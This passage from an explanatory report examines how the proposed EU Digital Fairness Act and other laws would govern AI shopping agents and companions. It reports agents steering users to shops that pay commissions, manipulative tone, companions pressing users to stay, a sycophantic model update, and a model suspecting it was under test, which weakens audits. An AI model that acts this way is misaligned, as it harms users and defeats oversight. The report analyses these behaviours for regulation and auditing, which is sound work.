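The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. A directive takes effect through national laws, so 27 versions now exist. As a regulation, the act would apply directly throughout the EU. It would also let the Commission itself investigate and fine companies in large cross-border cases, which it cannot do now, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

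Companies would have 12 months to comply once the act entered into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this as short for a law that would make businesses across Europe redesign their websites and apps. But the act must be negotiated before it can enter into force, and *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of German experts' reactions, cites a timetable under which it would apply fully to companies by 2030 at the latest.

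The Commission estimates that the act and a parallel reform of enforcement could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 per resident. That figure includes the value of people's lost time.

### What Article 26 requires of shopping agents

Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention, whether or not the software counts as AI. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš cites a law firm's view that the definition could include simple shopping tools with fixed rules. The article would apply both to a shop's own agent and to an independent one that buys from many shops.

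When people first use such an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- the agent asks them to confirm every contract
- the agent asks only about some contracts, according to criteria they set, such as a maximum price
- the agent never asks

People could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, an agent would have to give key facts such as the price and the seller's identity. People would keep their normal consumer rights even if the agent acted alone. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not apply to an agent that chooses insurance or invests savings, although other EU rules cover those markets.

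Article 26(4)(b) overrides the chosen setting when the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract or has any other conflict of interest involving the merchant. The agent must then disclose the conflict and ask the user to confirm. The disclosure is meant to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work is cited in the Commission's impact assessment, considers the rules on agents the most innovative part of the proposal, according to Dolejš.

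Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, calls the clause a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". An agent funded by subscriptions could buy things on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask whenever it proposed a shop that paid it.

The comparison with loyalty goes too far, though. In the headphones example, the agent would have to disclose the commission and ask the user to confirm the $64 purchase. But nothing in Legal 500's account of the clause suggests that the agent would have to mention the $60 pair, even though that information is the most likely to change the user's mind.

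The agent's maker might also prefer the shop that pays it, even after disclosing the payment. Suppose 1,000 users want the headphones and 300 refuse to buy from that shop after reading the disclosure. The maker earns 700 × $5.12 = $3,584, but would earn nothing if it sent everyone to the cheaper shop. Disclosure would make the cheaper shop the better choice for the maker only if enough users left for another agent, which would raise d in the first section's inequality, m > dV + qF.

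Another part of the act deals with subscriptions that people forget to cancel. When a free trial ends, a company would have to remind the customer, and could start charging only if the customer expressly agreed. Busch supports the rule but points out that it applies only to free trials, so a company could avoid it by charging one euro for the trial.

### Whether people will read another notice

The main objection to disclosure is that people ignore it. Labels had no significant effect in the bookshop experiment. Disclosure made matters worse in the coin-jar experiment, because advisers exaggerated more when guessers were told about the advisers' incentive.

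Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, fears that the act's controls for addictive features will repeat the failure of cookie banners, which companies made so hard to get through that they discredited the privacy rules behind them. Confirmation requests could fail in the same way. A shop's own agent would be especially likely to make too many of them, since most shops earn more on some products than on others. If regulators treated every such difference as a conflict, the agent could hardly buy anything without asking.

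A confirmation request has one advantage over a label because the agent can't buy anything until the user responds. People use agents to save time, so an agent that keeps interrupting them is a worse product. A maker might therefore give up commissions to let its agent work without interruptions, even if nobody read the notices. This incentive is probably weak now, because most people still click "buy" themselves.

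Software could also read the disclosures. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, which Busch wrote before the Commission published its proposal, points out that disclosure rules assume a human reader with limited attention. It recommends building information duties into the technical protocols that agents and shops use to communicate. An agent could then take account of every shop's terms with almost no effort. But this would not solve the headphones problem, because the agent's maker has the conflict of interest. A program made by someone else would have to check the agent's choices.

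### Deceptive design and the blacklist

Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would apply to every trader with a website or app, while a similar rule in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms.

The act also has a blacklist of 62 practices that are always illegal. Ten are dark patterns, including fake notifications, false impressions of scarcity, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator would have to prove only that the company used the practice, not that it affected anyone. Article 5(4)(c) similarly makes any breach of the act's new digital rules automatically an unfair commercial practice. An agent that bought from a paying shop without asking for confirmation would therefore break the law even if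 the purchase was a bargain.

The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist without going through the full legislative process. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but want it to cover offline practices too. The power would be useful for regulating agents, since a language model can invent a new sales trick in any conversation. An agent that falsely tells a user that only two pairs of headphones remain is probably already using a blacklisted practice. An agent that describes every unsponsored product in a flat tone, as some models did in the bookshop experiment, is not using any of the listed practices reported so far. A regulator would have to rely on the general ban in Article 10 and show that the tone was likely to manipulate people.

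The proposal also affects AI companions that try to stop users from leaving. It clarifies that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, so consumer law can apply even when the user buys nothing. A companion that asked a user three times to stay might be making "repeated attempts" to reverse a decision, but one that hinted only once that it had more to say might not be.

Article 17 recognises that some AI interactions and features such as autoplay can encourage compulsive use, but for the most part it requires only an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because this might disrupt business models. She worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence against claims of manipulation.

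It is less clear whether any of these rules protect agents from shops. CERRE noted in July that EU law protects people from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. Article 10 also refers to consumers. If a shop's page layout leads an agent to buy an inferior laptop, as happened in the *CAVEAT* experiment, a court could decide either that the shop had distorted the consumer's purchase or that it had deceived no consumer, because no consumer saw the page.

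### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers a system only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They cause someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
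4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act does not require proof that the company intended to cause harm, so it can apply to manipulation that training produced unintentionally. But the threshold for harm is high. An extra $4 for headphones is not significant harm to a buyer. A regulator might argue that $4 from each of ten million people is significant harm to a group, but it would have to persuade a court. An AI companion that talks an isolated user out of taking essential medicine is a much clearer case.

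Akbulut and colleagues distinguish outcome harm from process harm. The AI Act covers manipulation only if it causes outcome harm or a real risk of it. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would also cover process harm, so it could reach many small manipulations that the AI Act does not.

### Who answers for what an agent says

American law has no general equivalent of Article 26. The FTC relies mainly on the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires the company to have intended harm. In September 2024, when the FTC announced five cases involving AI, it stressed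 that existing law contains no exemption for AI.

A company that blames its AI agent for an error can still be held liable. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

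Responsibility for an agent's false statement is therefore fairly easy to assign when a company runs the agent for its own customers. Responsibility for errors is harder to assign when an independent agent acts for the user, as with the flight booked for the wrong day in the last section. CERRE warns that existing EU rules provide little guidance on how to divide such losses, which gives consumers less reason to trust agents and companies less reason to offer them.

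Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. Data protection law also limits what an agent's maker may do with the information the agent collects. The maker must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. People have an absolute right to stop a company from using their data for direct marketing. A user who lets an agent read their email to find a flight confirmation could therefore insist that the agent's maker not use the same messages to target ads.

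### Proving a breach, and making the fine large enough

Bans are hard to enforce when the regulator has to prove why an agent made a choice. An agent may pick a more expensive shop because the shop delivers faster, because it pays a commission, or because the model, for unexplained reasons, favors pages with a certain layout. The company that runs the agent has most of the evidence.

Article 26(4)(b) would partly avoid this problem. To prove a breach, a regulator would need records of the payment and of a purchase made without confirmation, but would not have to explain what the model was doing. Training is harder to police, because if a company trained its model on a signal that happened to favour certain shops, there might be no payment to find.

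The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Suppose that an operator with a turnover of €1 billion, and so a maximum fine of €60 million, earns €20 million a year by steering users illegally. After one year, the operator would lose money on average only if its chance of getting the maximum fine was above one in three. After three years, it would have earned €60 million, so even if it were certain to get the maximum fine, it would only lose what it had gained. Deterrence therefore depends as much on the speed of enforcement as on the maximum fine.

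Three retail associations want lawmakers to concentrate on enforcement and real gaps in the law, without adding burdens for companies that already comply, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an article sponsored by the trade group EuroCommerce. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but argues that the practices spread anyway, in part because regulators had to prove unfairness through complicated legal assessments. A blacklist would make enforcement cheaper, which meets part of the retailers' demand. But it would do little for small shops that have never used dark patterns and still have to pay a lawyer to check their websites.

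### What a loyal agent would do

Trustees, lawyers and some financial advisers already owe a duty of loyalty to the people they serve. Without those people's informed consent, they may not let their own interests conflict with their clients' or beneficiaries' interests, or profit secretly from their position. Courts can enforce this duty strictly. In *Boardman v Phipps*, a British case from 1966, a solicitor bought shares in a company using information he had obtained while acting for a family trust. He acted honestly, and the trust also made money. The House of Lords still made him hand over his profit, less a payment for his work, because he had not obtained proper consent.

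For the headphones, suppose that the user wants the lowest total price with delivery by Friday, and has said that they would pay up to $90. A loyal agent would have to:

1. write down those requirements and ask about anything important that is missing
2. search shops that pay no commission as well as those that do
3. compare full prices, including delivery, without counting what its maker earns
4. keep the $90 limit from sellers, who could use it to charge more
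5. tell the user about any commission, and either pass it on or get permission to keep it
6. keep a record of the options it considered, so that someone could check the choice later.

A loyal agent would choose the $60 pair unless the maker passes on enough of the commission to make the $64 pair cheaper for the user. If the maker passes on all of it, the $64 pair costs the user $58.88, which is $1.12 less than the $60 pair. If the user agrees to let the maker keep 50 cents, the user still saves 62 cents. A duty of loyalty can therefore allow commissions, as long as the maker doesn't keep them at the user's expense or without the user's knowledge.

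Another solution is for every shop to pay the same fixed fee per sale. The agent's maker would then have no reason to prefer one shop to another, although it would still earn more if the user bought something. An equal percentage would not work as well, because the maker would earn more from the more expensive shop. At 8%, it would earn $4.80 from the shop charging $60 and $5.12 from the shop charging $64.

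### Separating engagement from design

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* applies the duty of loyalty to how companies develop their models. It proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the model's behaviour, because training on engagement creates a conflict of interest before any harm occurs. For example, people with a target for daily users would not decide how an AI companion responds when a user says goodbye.

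Banks have tried something similar. In 2003, ten large investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and separate research from investment banking to settle allegations that their analysts had praised companies to help win banking business from them. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts whose firms did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations about it. But they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones, and analysts' recommendations became less informative overall.

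An AI company would have to separate data as well as people. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update over the objections of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Physically separating the engagement team would not have changed that decision. The design team would have needed both the authority to reject a popular version and a training signal that did not already reward popularity.

### Whether loyalty is too vague or too expensive

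A court can judge whether an agent served its user's best interest even if, as critics say, nobody can define that interest precisely. One person may want the cheapest headphones, another the most durable, and a third something they will regret buying. The court can ask whether the agent followed the user's instructions, searched reasonably and ignored its maker's commission, much as courts examine how a trustee reached a decision. It is still unclear how much searching is reasonable, and the *CAVEAT* experiment showed that more careful searching takes longer.

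Khan and Pozen (2019) raise a deeper objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Directors of American companies usually owe duties to shareholders, and it is hard to see how a company that earns its money from advertising could also be loyal to the users whose attention it sells. One reply is that a law protecting users would limit what directors may do for shareholders, as pollution and safety laws do. But the objection remains strong against a mild duty that doesn't change the business model, because every decision about that model would raise the same conflict.

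Research on human financial advisers suggests that such duties can help. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compared sales of annuities, a type of retirement product, in American states with different rules. Where brokers owed clients a fiduciary duty, which includes loyalty, clients' risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points a year higher, or $250 a year on savings of $100,000.

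A strict duty of loyalty could leave good shopping agents to people who can afford $20 a month, if it stops companies from funding free agents through commissions. Britain banned commissions on most investment advice at the end of 2012, so advisers had to charge their clients openly. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the government and the financial regulator, concluded that many people with modest savings could not get advice at a price they were willing to pay. The ban was not the only cause, but it ended a form of payment that had made advice seem free.

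Software costs much less to provide than an hour with an adviser, so this outcome is less likely. A free agent could also carry labelled ads that had no effect on its choices, or charge all shops the same fee. These options would probably bring in less money than selling recommendations, so some free agents would get worse or disappear. Whether users would be better off depends on how much the steering had been costing them. A free agent that adds $4 to each of 100 purchases a year costs its user $400, more than the $240 price of a year's subscription.

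American lawmakers have considered loyalty duties for online services before. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced in 2018, would have banned online services from using people's data in ways that benefited the service and foreseeably caused those people material harm. Congress did not pass it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is still a draft.

An agent's loyalty to its users would also not protect the people competing with those users for tickets or appointments. Those competitors need other rules, such as the BOTS Act.

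### Tests, audits and certificates

Some of this could happen without a new law if users could tell which agents serve them well and chose those. The tests of sponsored flights and companions' farewells described earlier found large differences between products, and a company that did well could advertise its score.

Agents are easier to test than people, because a tester can send an agent the same request thousands of times and change only the commission. If the commission has no effect, the agent should choose each shop equally often with and without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often the agent chooses a shop, a tester would need about 1,600 purchases with the commission and 1,600 without it. An outsider usually cannot change the real commission, so the operator would have to cooperate, or a regulator would have to order it to.

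Tests have weaknesses too. Some models suspect they are being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did while running its simulated vending machine, and an operator could change an agent's system prompt the day after an audit. Auditors would therefore have to test the live product repeatedly and without warning.

A certificate can also mislead. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites displaying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which certified sites for a fee, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The seal was not very hard to get, and disreputable sites had the most to gain from it. AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for AI agents, covers areas such as security, safety and reliability, but an agent could do well on all of these and still favour the shops that pay its maker.

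Who pays an auditor matters, just as who pays an agent does. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.
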